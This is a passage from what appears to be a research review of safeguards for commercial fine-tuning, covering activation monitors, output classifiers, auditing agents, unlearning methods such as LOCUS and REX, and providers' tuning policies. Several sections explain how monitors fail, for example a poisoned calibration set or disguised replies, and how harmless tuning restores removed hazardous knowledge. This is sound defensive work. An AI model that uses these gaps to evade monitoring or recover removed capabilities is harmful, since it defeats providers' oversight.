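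Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured a change of this size. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests on public model updates. In one test it fell by half or more, which made that monitor too lenient. Most of these updates were new releases by developers, so customers' fine-tuning jobs might cause larger or smaller shifts.

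A provider can restore the monitor's false-alarm rate after fine-tuning by running a stored set of harmless requests through the tuned model and resetting the threshold so that 1% exceed it again. Mapping the activations back is no substitute, since Shire and Kim found that it preserved the ranking but often left the false-alarm rate far from its target. The provider should use its own requests rather than a customer's traffic, because when an attacker had replaced 1% of the stored requests with well-chosen harmful ones, the reset monitor caught less than 2% of harmful requests.

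### Classifiers that read the replies

An output classifier is an output filter that uses a trained model to judge each reply. Microsoft applies its filters to both original and fine-tuned models.

The most detailed public account of such a system is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes classifiers for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version judged requests and replies separately, so a dangerous reply could look harmless if the attacker had asked the model to replace chemical names with innocent words. The newer version reads each reply together with the request. In tests where people tried to break the system, serious failures fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. That is about half the rate, although two failures are too few to measure it precisely.

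To save compute, a lightweight probe on the model's activations screens all traffic, and a stronger classifier examines only what the probe flags. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier one. If the phone company's assistant handled 100,000 exchanges a month and its traffic were typical, that would mean 50 flags instead of 380. The earlier system added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. Reading requests and replies together raised that overhead by about half, and later changes cut it by a factor of 40, so the final system may add only about 1%.

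In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit at Google DeepMind. Their work informed the monitors that Google now uses against requests for help with cyberattacks. Their system uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of requests sent to the language model, the system made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the margin of error was wide. The probes did worse on kinds of input missing from their training, especially long documents.

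In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a probe cut the estimated rate of successful attacks that went unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still got through unnoticed for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

All three systems protect models that the developer itself trained. A separate classifier that takes only text as input should work equally well on a tuned model, because the customer's training doesn't change the classifier. The parts that use activations would need a new threshold for each tuned model.

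### Reviewing an account across jobs

If an attacker revises a rejected file until it passes, the final version looks acceptable by itself, but the account's history still contains the rejected ones. A provider can look for repeated failures in the same category, a series of jobs that each start from the model the previous job produced, or a burst of flagged requests soon after a model goes into use.

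Microsoft monitors use for suspicious patterns, though some large customers can apply to have this monitoring changed. When OpenAI announced tuning for GPT-4o in 2024, it said it continuously ran automated safety tests on tuned models and monitored how customers used them. Neither company says how often these checks uncover misuse.

An honest customer can produce a similar history. If Ayala's organisation had kept resubmitting its classifier data, its record would have shown repeated failures for violence. Account review therefore works better for flagging cases to a person than for banning customers automatically. It also requires the provider to keep records, although these can be limited to scores, categories and dates. A provider that deletes training files, as Amazon does, could still keep these records.

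### Six checks compared

| Check | What it sees | What it misses | When it acts | Cost | False alarms | Demands on privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data classifier | Each training example | Harm from data that look harmless | Before training | Low: one reading of the file | Unpublished; fall mostly on sensitive subjects | Software reads the whole file |
| Pre-tuning evaluation | The original model and trial tunings | Effects peculiar to one customer's file | Before the provider offers the model | High, but once per model | Could keep a safe model off the market | None |
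| Post-tuning evaluation | The tuned model's answers to test questions | Behaviour the questions don't trigger | After training, before use | Moderate: 13 minutes in one OpenAI job | Common near the pass mark | Low: needs the model, not the file |
| Auditing agent | The file and both models | 44% of attacks at the published setting | After training, before use | About $1 for a basic audit | 1%, from one audit in 100 | High: another AI model reads the file |
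| Activation monitor | The model's internal state during each request | Kinds of harm or input absent from its training | During use | Very low, plus a new threshold for each job | 1% can become 15% without a reset | Processes every request but need not store it |
| Output classifier | Each reply, ideally with its request | Disguised replies and subjects outside its categories | During use | Perhaps 1% to 23% of running costs | 0.05% of traffic in Anthropic's system | Reads every exchange; human review needs stored text |

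The false-alarm rates in the table can't be ranked because they measure different things. The auditor's 1% applies to audits of whole jobs, and a customer could lose a tuned model with each false alarm. Anthropic's 0.05% applies to single exchanges, so a mistake loses the user one reply.

Checks during use can respond to an attack that every earlier check missed, but they intrude on privacy for as long as the customer uses the model. The intrusion is greatest for a company like the phone company, whose subscribers' bills pass through the model every day. Microsoft limits it only for its tests of tuned models, which it runs in private workspaces in the customer's own region.

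### Which checks could notice returned knowledge

As tested, the auditing agent is instructed to check whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests and whether its answers could do harm, but not whether it has more knowledge than the original. A model that had regained knowledge of biological weapons and still refused to discuss them would probably get a low score. A provider could add WMDP to the auditor's tools and list the knowledge that unlearning had removed, but the auditor might then refuse to do the test. Egler and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to deal with biological weapons at all.

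The weight audit by Bao and colleagues has the same limit because its references represent compliance and refusal. It could in principle use another reference built from trial tunings that restored removed knowledge, but they did not try this.

Evaluations run before and after tuning can measure returned knowledge directly if they include a test such as WMDP. A data classifier can't measure it, because benign relearning restores knowledge without putting hazardous text in the training file. Kassem and colleagues compared activations on general text, but they warn that such text represents rare abilities poorly, so this method may also miss returned knowledge.

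An output classifier for biological weapons can block a dangerous answer whether the model regained the knowledge or never lost it, so it offers some protection against both failures. But it acts only when the model answers a dangerous question. Until then the provider doesn't know that the knowledge is back, and a blocked answer doesn't show which failure caused it. Similarly, an activation monitor trained on requests about biological weapons can flag a dangerous question, but the flag doesn't show whether the model knows the answer.

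The monitor in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) comes closer. It uses the main directions of the weight change between a model and its tuned or unlearned version. It records the range over which ordinary requests activate each direction, then flags any request outside that range. In three models that had gone through unlearning or similar training, including the RMU version of Zephyr, it flagged between 36% and 95% of requests on the removed subjects, apparently because those requests still activated the change that unlearning had made.

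A provider might turn this into a test by asking the tuned model questions on the removed subject and checking whether they still activate the same directions as strongly as they did before tuning. A weaker response could mean that tuning had begun to undo the unlearning. However, Zhong and Raghunathan did not study models that had relearned anything, and the signal might be too weak to rely on, since the detection rate was as low as 36% for one model.

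### When two checks are better than one

Suppose a provider uses two checks, and each misses 20% of harmful jobs. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

Suppose a provider runs two checks on fine-tuning jobs, and each check misses 20% of the harmful ones. If the errors are independent, both checks miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which is 40 out of 1,000 harmful jobs. If both checks miss the same jobs, the provider still misses 20%, or 200. If the second check catches half of what the first missed, the provider misses 100.

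Running the same check twice rarely gives independent errors. Suppose an auditor always detects half of the attacks and misses the other half 40% of the time. It misses 20% of attacks on average, but two audits of the same job would both miss 8%, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent, because the same attacks are hard to detect each time. The actual auditor's poor results on number sequences suggest that real audits have this problem.

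Two checks can also produce more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 1% of honest jobs and the provider blocks any job that either check flags, it blocks up to 2% of honest jobs. If it blocks only jobs that both flag, false alarms fall to 0.01%, assuming independent errors, but the provider misses 36% of harmful jobs instead of 4%. As a compromise, the provider can run the cheap check on every job and send only the flagged ones to an auditing agent. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but the agent never examines the harmful jobs that the first check missed.

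The most common pair of checks is a classifier on the training data and a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests. This is close to the worst combination for detecting returned knowledge, because the same fine-tuning jobs can escape both. Adding a knowledge test such as WMDP would help more than improving either check.

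## Methods meant to keep a removal in place during tuning

Testing a tuned model can show that a customer's job has weakened refusals or restored removed knowledge, but only after it has happened. A provider can also try to limit the damage to refusals by changing how the job runs or repairing the tuned model afterwards. Nearly all the methods researchers have tested for keeping knowledge removed are applied before the customer's job, and some have to start before pretraining.

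### Protecting refusals during a job

The loss in an ordinary fine-tuning job has no term for how the model handles harmful requests, so a provider can add one. It can mix its own refusal examples into the customer's data, penalise the model for moving away from its original weights, or do both:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{customer}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{refusals}}(\theta) + \mu\, \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{original}} \rVert_1$$

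The first term is the usual loss on the phone company's billing answers, the second is the same kind of loss on the provider's refusal examples, and the third adds up how far every weight has moved. If λ and μ are too small, they protect nothing, but if they are too large, the model learns less about bills. Another approach, gradient surgery, keeps the customer's loss but removes the part of each update that would weaken refusals.

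Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods, usually testing each on their own models with their own judges. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, software that runs many of these methods under the same conditions, in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data, then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven safety tests. The average fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and data.

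The table shows the effect of three remedies in four of those cases, with higher figures meaning more refusals. The weight patch and the unlearning came after the fine-tuning job, while gradient surgery replaced the ordinary training. The unlearning method, NPO, here targeted harmful answers instead of hazardous knowledge.

| Model and training data | Original | Tuned | Weight patch | Gradient surgery | NPO |
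| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Many of the protected models refused more than the original did, which isn't necessarily good. A model that refuses 99.1% of harmful requests may also refuse many harmless ones, and Seth and colleagues warn that their average doesn't show whether it does.

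Complete scores for the customer's task were available only in the maths and law cases. Gradient surgery scored 8.9 points higher than ordinary tuning in maths and 10.1 points higher in law, perhaps because ordinary tuning had damaged some of the model's general skill. But seven other methods that act during training barely improved on having no protection. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

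Simply limiting how far the weights move can also reduce the improvements that tuning brings outside the customer's task. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, tuned two small models on seven tasks with a penalty like the third term above. The models reached 98.6% of the task score that ordinary tuning gave them, but kept only 39% of the gains that ordinary tuning produced on many tests outside the customer's task.

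### Repairing a tuned model

A provider can also run the job normally and then edit the weights. For the weight patch in the table, the provider first makes a safer copy of the original model by preference tuning. It then adds the difference between the two to the customer's tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{safer}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

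This takes seconds and needs no data from the customer, but the strength α has to be right. Seth and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, which cut its refusals on one set of harmful requests from 87.0% to 57.5%. With α at 0.2, the patch raised refusals to 72.0%, recovering about half of what the model had lost, while its score on medical exam questions fell from 50.6% to 50.0%. A full-strength patch cut refusals to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%. A method that patches some layers more than others also raised refusals to 72.0% and scored 53.1% on the exam.

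A repair can also restore general refusals without fixing the harm that matters most to the customer. In another case, Seth and colleagues tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, and a repair raised it to 93.5%. But when prompts pushed the model towards unfair lending, it cited attributes such as sex or religion in 66.7% of its answers before tuning, 95.8% after tuning and 91.7% after the repair.

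Abro and Tahir's repair method needs only the weights before and after tuning, and a provider has both. It breaks the change in each weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

where the singular value s_i gives the strength of pattern i. Their theory is that a few strong patterns carry what the customer wanted, while the many weak ones are noise left over from training on random batches. The method deletes every pattern below a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median singular value, and adds the rest back to the original weights.

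On average, the repair preserved 97.3% of the tuned models' scores on the customer's task. Its effect on refusals was partial and uneven. Commonsense training cut Qwen3.5-4B's refusals of harmful requests from 96.0% to 81.0%, and the repair brought them back to 94.5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same training cut refusals from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the repair raised them to 84.0%. Medical training raised Qwen's refusals from 95.0% to 99.5%, but the repair then lowered them to 91.5%, below the starting rate.

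As designed, this repair would do nothing for a service that uses LoRA. A rank-16 LoRA update has at most 16 singular values above zero. In a matrix with thousands of rows and columns, the median singular value is therefore zero, which makes the threshold zero, and the method deletes nothing. Abro and Tahir tested it on models in which training had changed all the weights.

Neither study tried to repair a model that had regained unlearned knowledge. Deleting weak patterns might help if those patterns restored the knowledge. But training that reverses unlearning could also produce a strong pattern, which the method keeps.

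### Unlearning against a simulated attacker

A provider can try to keep knowledge from returning by making the unlearning harder to reverse. Yoon and colleagues tried this by paraphrasing the forget set, and others have changed the unlearning procedure.

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training. It makes a copy of the model and trains the copy on the forget set, as an attacker would. It then computes the update that would make the copy worse at the hazardous subject and applies it to the main model. Repeating this is meant to produce weights from which the model relearns the subject slowly. TAR hasn't held up well in later comparisons. It was one of the seven methods that barely helped in SafeTune, though that test measured refusals rather than knowledge.

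*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests why training a copy might help. Ordinary unlearning may switch off the part of the network that holds the knowledge. Gradients then no longer reach that part, so further unlearning can't erase it. Training the copy would switch that part back on, so gradients could reach it again.

Their own method, MUDMAN, keeps the simulated attacker and adds a rule about which weights may change. For each weight, let g_u be the gradient for unlearning the forget set and g_r the gradient for doing well on the retain set, averaged over recent batches. Then

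$$g = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } g_u \text{ and } g_r \text{ have the same sign} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

MUDMAN changes a weight only if the change is expected to also help, or at least not hurt, performance on the retain set. Earlier methods damaged the model's general ability and then tried to restore it with further training. MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning gradients, which otherwise shrink as unlearning proceeds, and changes only one kind of matrix in each layer.

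Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN beat TAR by 40% after retraining on text about the removed subject. The version of TAR they used lacked one of its original steps. The largest of their three models had only a billion parameters, and the score on WMDP biology was just 43.5% with no unlearning, so there was little knowledge to remove. They also chose each method's settings through hundreds of trials that ended in the same retraining procedure. A provider can't do that, because it doesn't know what its customers will upload or which settings they will choose. The researchers suggest using Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains on separate facts, to find out whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

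### A more selective edit

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, try to find where a model uses hazardous knowledge before they change the model. Their method, LOCUS, pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps the activations of one component at a time between the two. They treat a component as important if the swap makes the model less likely to choose the right answer to the hazardous question.

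Within those components, LOCUS compares the activations for the paired questions and finds a few directions that account for most of the difference. It drops whatever part of those directions overlaps with ordinary tasks and removes the rest from the weights:

$$W \leftarrow W\,(I - \lambda\, Q Q^{\top})$$

The columns of Q are the remaining directions, and λ sets how much of them to remove. A short round of unlearning follows, limited to about 1% of the parameters in the chosen components.

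On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS cut the WMDP biology score from 64.8% to 37.8% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. Das and Roy then trained the unlearned model with LoRA on 100 WMDP biology examples excluded from the test. The table compares this model with models unlearned by older methods.

| Training steps | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | Activation-based unlearning | LOCUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
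| 0 | 38.9% | 40.7% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 49.8% | 48.2% | 40.1% |
| 25 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 55.6% | 44.5% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 62.1% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 58.4% |

LOCUS slowed the recovery but didn't stop it. After 100 steps, about 24% of the removal was left, compared with 1% for gradient ascent, and the score was still climbing. About a quarter of the removal was also left in Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini.

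This test was harsh in one way, because the examples came from the benchmark itself. Some of the gain may be new learning or better test-taking, and a comparison with a model never trained on the biology would have helped to show how much. Das and Roy did not test tuning on harmless data from other subjects, which is what the phone company would upload.

Their results also show that looking for leftover knowledge inside a model has limits. After LOCUS, linear probes on the affected layers were right about 31.5% of the time, compared with roughly 68% after the older methods. By that measure most of the knowledge was gone, yet 100 short training steps raised the score by more than 20 points.

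### Knowledge that the model never learned

If a provider filters hazardous text out of the pretraining data, harmless fine-tuning can't restore the hazardous knowledge because the model never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately retrained their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on text related to biological threats. The models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

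That is a much harder test than the October 2026 experiments, in which 250 million tokens of harmless instructions were enough to undo most unlearning. A customer could run a job of that size, but to teach a filtered model about biological weapons, they would have to upload text on the subject. A data classifier can look for such text, so screening might protect a filtered model, even though it can't stop harmless data from undoing unlearning.

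The protection depends on the filter, since the model learns from any hazardous documents the filter misses. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining.

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can start from a finished model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) combines it with unlearning. The researchers first used unlearning to remove a subject from a small model, then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the first model's predictions. The first model may still contain the removed knowledge in a hidden form, but its predictions don't show it, so the new model has little chance to learn it.

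In one set of tests, the team removed Korean from a model that knew Korean and English. In another, they removed some arithmetic operations and kept the rest. They then trained student models to copy the unlearned models, and retrained both on what they had removed. The students relearned it much more slowly. This held for all three unlearning methods in the study, including RMU and gradient difference, which suggests that copying slowed the relearning.

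This method takes a lot of compute because each student trained for as many steps as the original pretraining. A less demanding version starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model, made by adding noise to its weights. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. That is still a lot of compute for a leading provider. The clearest results also come from small models and artificial subjects.

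### Confining knowledge to parts a provider can remove

A developer can leave hazardous text in the pretraining data and control where the model stores what it learns from it. In SGTM, a method that Shilov and colleagues published in 2025, text labelled as hazardous updates only a reserved set of parameters, which the developer deletes after pretraining. SGTM is meant to handle labelling errors better than filtering the data does.

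Shilov and colleagues tried this on a small model trained on Wikipedia, aiming to remove its knowledge of biology. Deliberate retraining took seven times as many steps to restore that knowledge as it did after RMU. GRAM, which Roland and colleagues published in 2026, uses a modular design for a related purpose, to control who can use particular capabilities that a model learns in pretraining.

Both methods need a model trained from scratch. REX, the method that Jin and colleagues introduced in October 2026, tries to do the same for a model that has already been through pretraining. It works on mixture-of-experts models, where a component called the router picks the K best-scoring sub-networks, or experts, for each token. The output for a token x is

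$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where E_i is expert i and g_i is the weight the router gives it. Qwen3.5 has 256 of these experts in each layer and uses eight at a time.

REX first adds eight new experts to every layer. To choose their starting weights, it counts how often the router picks each existing expert for forget-set text and for general text, then copies the eight with the largest difference. The new experts therefore begin with whatever the model uses specifically for the hazardous subject. REX also scales the originals down to between 30% and 70% of their strength, because at full strength they would compete with the copies, and setting them to zero would badly damage the model.

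The next step, gradient masking, lets forget-set text update only the new experts and general text update only the old ones. REX also switches the new experts off while the model processes general text, so the old ones have to process it without them. Nothing reinforces the hazardous knowledge in the old experts, and it gradually fades.

At the same time, REX trains the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and to keep other text away from them. If z is the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts, the extra loss for biology in Qwen3.5 is

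$$L_{\text{routing}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_h \max(0,\; 0.75 - z) & \text{on forget-set text} \\ \lambda_s \max(0,\; z - 0.02) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

The loss is zero once the new experts receive at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. A second penalty applies whenever a new expert comes close to ranking in the top eight for general text.

Finally, REX cuts the new experts out. In Qwen3.5, the cut alone lowered the WMDP biology score only from 81.8% to 62.9%, because much of the knowledge was still in the old experts and in parts of the model left frozen during training. A light round of RMU on what remained lowered the score to 32.4%. Putting the new experts back raised it to 80.8%, so they held most of the knowledge. Cutting the same number of randomly chosen old experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score.

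### Training before the cut and after it

In their main test of durability, Jin and colleagues tuned the models on the same 250 million tokens of harmless instructions that had undone RMU. Qwen3.5's biology score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. Intern-S2's rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, recovering nearly half of what REX had removed.

In both cases, however, the researchers put the removable experts back before training and cut them out again afterwards. With the experts attached, the router can send them anything related to the hazardous subject, and cutting them out then removes much of what they regain. Someone who has only the cut model can't put the experts back. A separate experiment, which the paper presents as a test of REX's components, starts the training from the cut model.

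| Model and subject | Original | After REX | Trained with experts, then cut | Cut, then trained | RMU alone, then trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 78.8% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 35.9% | 43.5% |
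| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 26.3% | 29.8% | 35.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 29.4% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 37.6% |

When training started from the cut model, Qwen3.5 regained about 60% of the biology that REX had removed, compared with about 20% when the experts were attached. Intern-S2 regained about 65% and Gemma 4 about half. The cut models still scored well below models treated with RMU alone, so REX removes something that RMU doesn't. But the headline result of 42.8% applies when the developer does the training, and someone who downloads the cut model should expect something closer to 63.0%.

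Each of these figures comes from a single run on the same harmless instructions. Jin and colleagues did not train any of the models on hazardous text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues did so with their filtered models. Nobody has compared REX with filtering under the same harmless training, so REX may do better or worse.

### REX in a fine-tuning API

A fine-tuning API suits REX better than an open release does, because the provider keeps the weights and runs the training. For each job, the provider could attach the experts, train on the customer's file, remove the experts and deploy what remains. The phone company would never handle the full model. If the phone company later wanted to train its assistant further, the provider could start from a stored version with the experts still attached.

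The same arrangement might help against a customer who uploads hazardous text, since the router should send that text to the experts that the provider is about to remove. Neither this use nor LoRA tuning has been tested, as Jin and colleagues trained all the weights. A LoRA job that changed only the layers every token passes through would leave the experts unchanged, so removing them would not remove what the model learned from the job.

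REX's removal was more lasting than that of RMU alone, but it also took away much more of the ordinary biology that a hospital or a drug company would want. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on a broad academic test by about five points, with most of the loss in biology and health. The model's average on the ten subjects in those fields fell from 86.9% to 66.9% and recovered only to 72.8% after the further training. On Intern-S2, REX lowered the average from 88.7% to 68.2%, whereas RMU alone had left it at 85.8%.

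Fine-tuning might not restore the removed capability for customers such as virology labs. If a lab uploaded its own papers, the router would probably classify many of them as related to the hazardous subject and send them to the removable experts. Removing those experts would then delete part of what the lab had paid to teach the model, unless the provider trusted the lab enough to leave them in.

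## Which models customers may tune, and who decides

A provider decides which customers may tune which of its models. In 2026 OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning API, while Microsoft let selected companies tune some of its newest models and gave customers more control over the training.

### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI had a handful of trusted partners test GPT-4o tuning for a couple of months before opening it to every paying developer (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). The price was $25 per million training tokens, which would not by itself have kept many customers out. At that price, the phone company's job of 1.8 million tokens would have cost $45, and a job as large as the one that undid most unlearning in the October 2026 experiments would have cost $6,250.

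OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning API in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job. On July 2, it shut out organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers can't create new jobs, but they can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI shuts down the models they were built on.

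For most of them, that will be very soon. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, along with every tuned version. A customer who starts a job just before the deadline for new jobs will be able to use the tuned model for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to run it on dedicated capacity. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave an earlier shutdown date, October 23, 2026, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini.

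OpenAI announced the January date only three months ahead. Its stated policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, and at least three months for specialised variants. It hasn't explained why these four models got three months' notice.

In an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI told customers it was closing the tuning service because fewer uses required tuning. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompts had become cheaper and faster than tuning. Neither the quoted passage nor OpenAI's public notices mention safety. Others have guessed at the company's reasons. A customer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, wonders whether the aim is to save money,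 and someone in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspects a shortage of computing power.

The closure will take tuned models with weakened refusals out of use, including those whose owners never noticed the damage. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Sawers reports that OpenAI won't add new models to the tuning service during the closure, so these customers will have to use prompts to get the behaviour they want. Outside researchers learned much of what they know about OpenAI's checks by tuning its models as ordinary customers, and after January they won't be able to repeat those tests on OpenAI's own service.

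### Old and new models at Microsoft

Microsoft also sells tuning of OpenAI's models, on a different timetable. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers that they could train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026 and use the tuned versions until March 31, 2027. Customers can train GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini until Microsoft retires the originals, then use the tuned versions for another year.

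A tuned model can therefore remain available after its original is withdrawn. To compare the two after a complaint, Microsoft would need to have kept either a private copy of the original or the original's test scores.

In May 2026 Microsoft also listed four open-weight models for tuning: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-32B, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral's Ministral-3B. The newest OpenAI model on the list was GPT-5, which customers could tune only with reinforcement learning. By June, according to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, GPT-5 tuning was generally available but by invitation only, and customers had to contact their account team for access. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its own API about six months later, on December 11, 2026.

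A data classifier has less to examine in reinforcement tuning, because the training examples end with a user's message and needn't include the answer the customer wants. Instead, a grader scores the model's answers, and the customer can write it as a short program or as instructions to another model. The examples could look harmless while the grader rewarded harmful answers, so a provider would have to check both. Microsoft pauses reinforcement tuning jobs when their cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume them.

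Microsoft gives some customers access to much newer models of its own. On November 17, 2026, it announced a coding model, MAI Code 2, and a cheaper version, Code 2 Flash (Microsoft AI, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). Microsoft says Code 2 Flash performs about as well as GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends to the customers it is turning away. AT&T and Toyota's software company, Woven by Toyota, had tuned Code 2 Flash by early December.

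Customer results in Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* suggest that prompting isn't always cheaper. AT&T reports that its tuned version does better than GPT-6.1 Sol, a larger OpenAI model, on routine analysis of its 5G network, at a fiftieth of the cost. Woven by Toyota tuned the model on its past fixes to driving software, and the tuned model then produced usable fixes in 44% of the cases where leading models' fixes had needed human rework. Microsoft chose these testimonials to sell the service, but a company that runs one narrow task millions of times has an obvious reason to prefer a small tuned model. The phone company might well be in the same position.

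Microsoft's Frontier Tuning service began as a private preview run by the company's own engineers. Microsoft (2026) said in June that the system learns in a managed environment from a customer's real workflows, tool use and test results. A provider can't fully screen this kind of training by reading a file of examples beforehand, because some of the training data is generated during the job.

### Customers who write the training loop

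In November 2026 Microsoft also released a public preview of Programmed Training. The customer writes the training loop, which is the program that determines how each update is computed, and Microsoft runs it on its own hardware (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*). Thinking Machines launched a similar service, Tinker, for open-weight models in 2025.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues could set only the number of epochs on OpenAI's service. A customer who writes the training loop can now choose the loss, the order of the data and the size of each step. The provider then can't rely on adding refusal examples to the loss or removing harmful parts of each update, because both protections are part of that loop. If the model stays on the provider's machines, the provider can still test the finished model, repair its weights or filter its replies.

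Microsoft plans to license the weights of its MAI models to companies, at first only through what it calls Frontier Company engagements. Dobler (2026), in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, reports that the licensed models may run only in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. If the restriction holds, Microsoft could in principle cut off a licensed model that someone was misusing, which it couldn't do with a downloaded one.

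Laurie Voss, who works at a company that makes tools for monitoring AI, described a similar pattern across the whole market in a comment quoted by Sawers. Voss said a few companies train models more than ever, with their own specialists and hardware, while most others now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model instead. If Voss is right, fewer customers will tune models, but those who do will have far more control over the training.

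### A comparison from 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices. In 2025, one of the index's indicators covered how companies protect safeguards from fine-tuning.

| Company | Weights | Tuning service listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Newest models protected | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon |
| Google DeepMind | Newest models protected; Gemma 3 27B and others released | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
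| OpenAI | Newest models protected | GPT-4o; o4-mini by reinforcement |
| xAI | Newest models protected; Grok 1 released | None |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick released | None |
| DeepSeek | Newest models released | None |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 Z1 32B released | None |

The institute recorded safety mitigations for all three companies with a tuning service, and no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of the released weights. The record is a useful list of what each company allowed, but it doesn't measure how well the mitigations work. For Google, the institute cites a guide to the Gemini API's safety settings, which control filters on the model's output. The indicator also groups all safeguards together, so a company could get credit for protecting refusals without any test of whether removed knowledge returns.

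The comparison also predates most of the changes at OpenAI and Microsoft. Sawers found in May 2026 that Google still offered tuning of Gemini and Amazon still offered tuning of Claude. Since December 2025, Amazon's Nova Forge service has also let companies build their own versions of Amazon's models from checkpoints saved during training. If a customer starts from a checkpoint that precedes refusal training, the model has no trained refusals for tuning to remove, and someone has to add them afterwards.

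By June 2026, Meta had a tuning service in limited preview. Customers had to request access and could tune only Llama 3.3 8B Instruct. They could download the tuned model, so Meta controlled who could use the service but not how customers used the model afterwards.

The table below shows the most recent offers for which there is a clear model and a clear rule about access.

| Service | Model | Who may tune it | As of |
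| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models | Active customers, until January 6, 2027 | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 models, o4-mini | Customers generally | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Invited customers | June 2026 |
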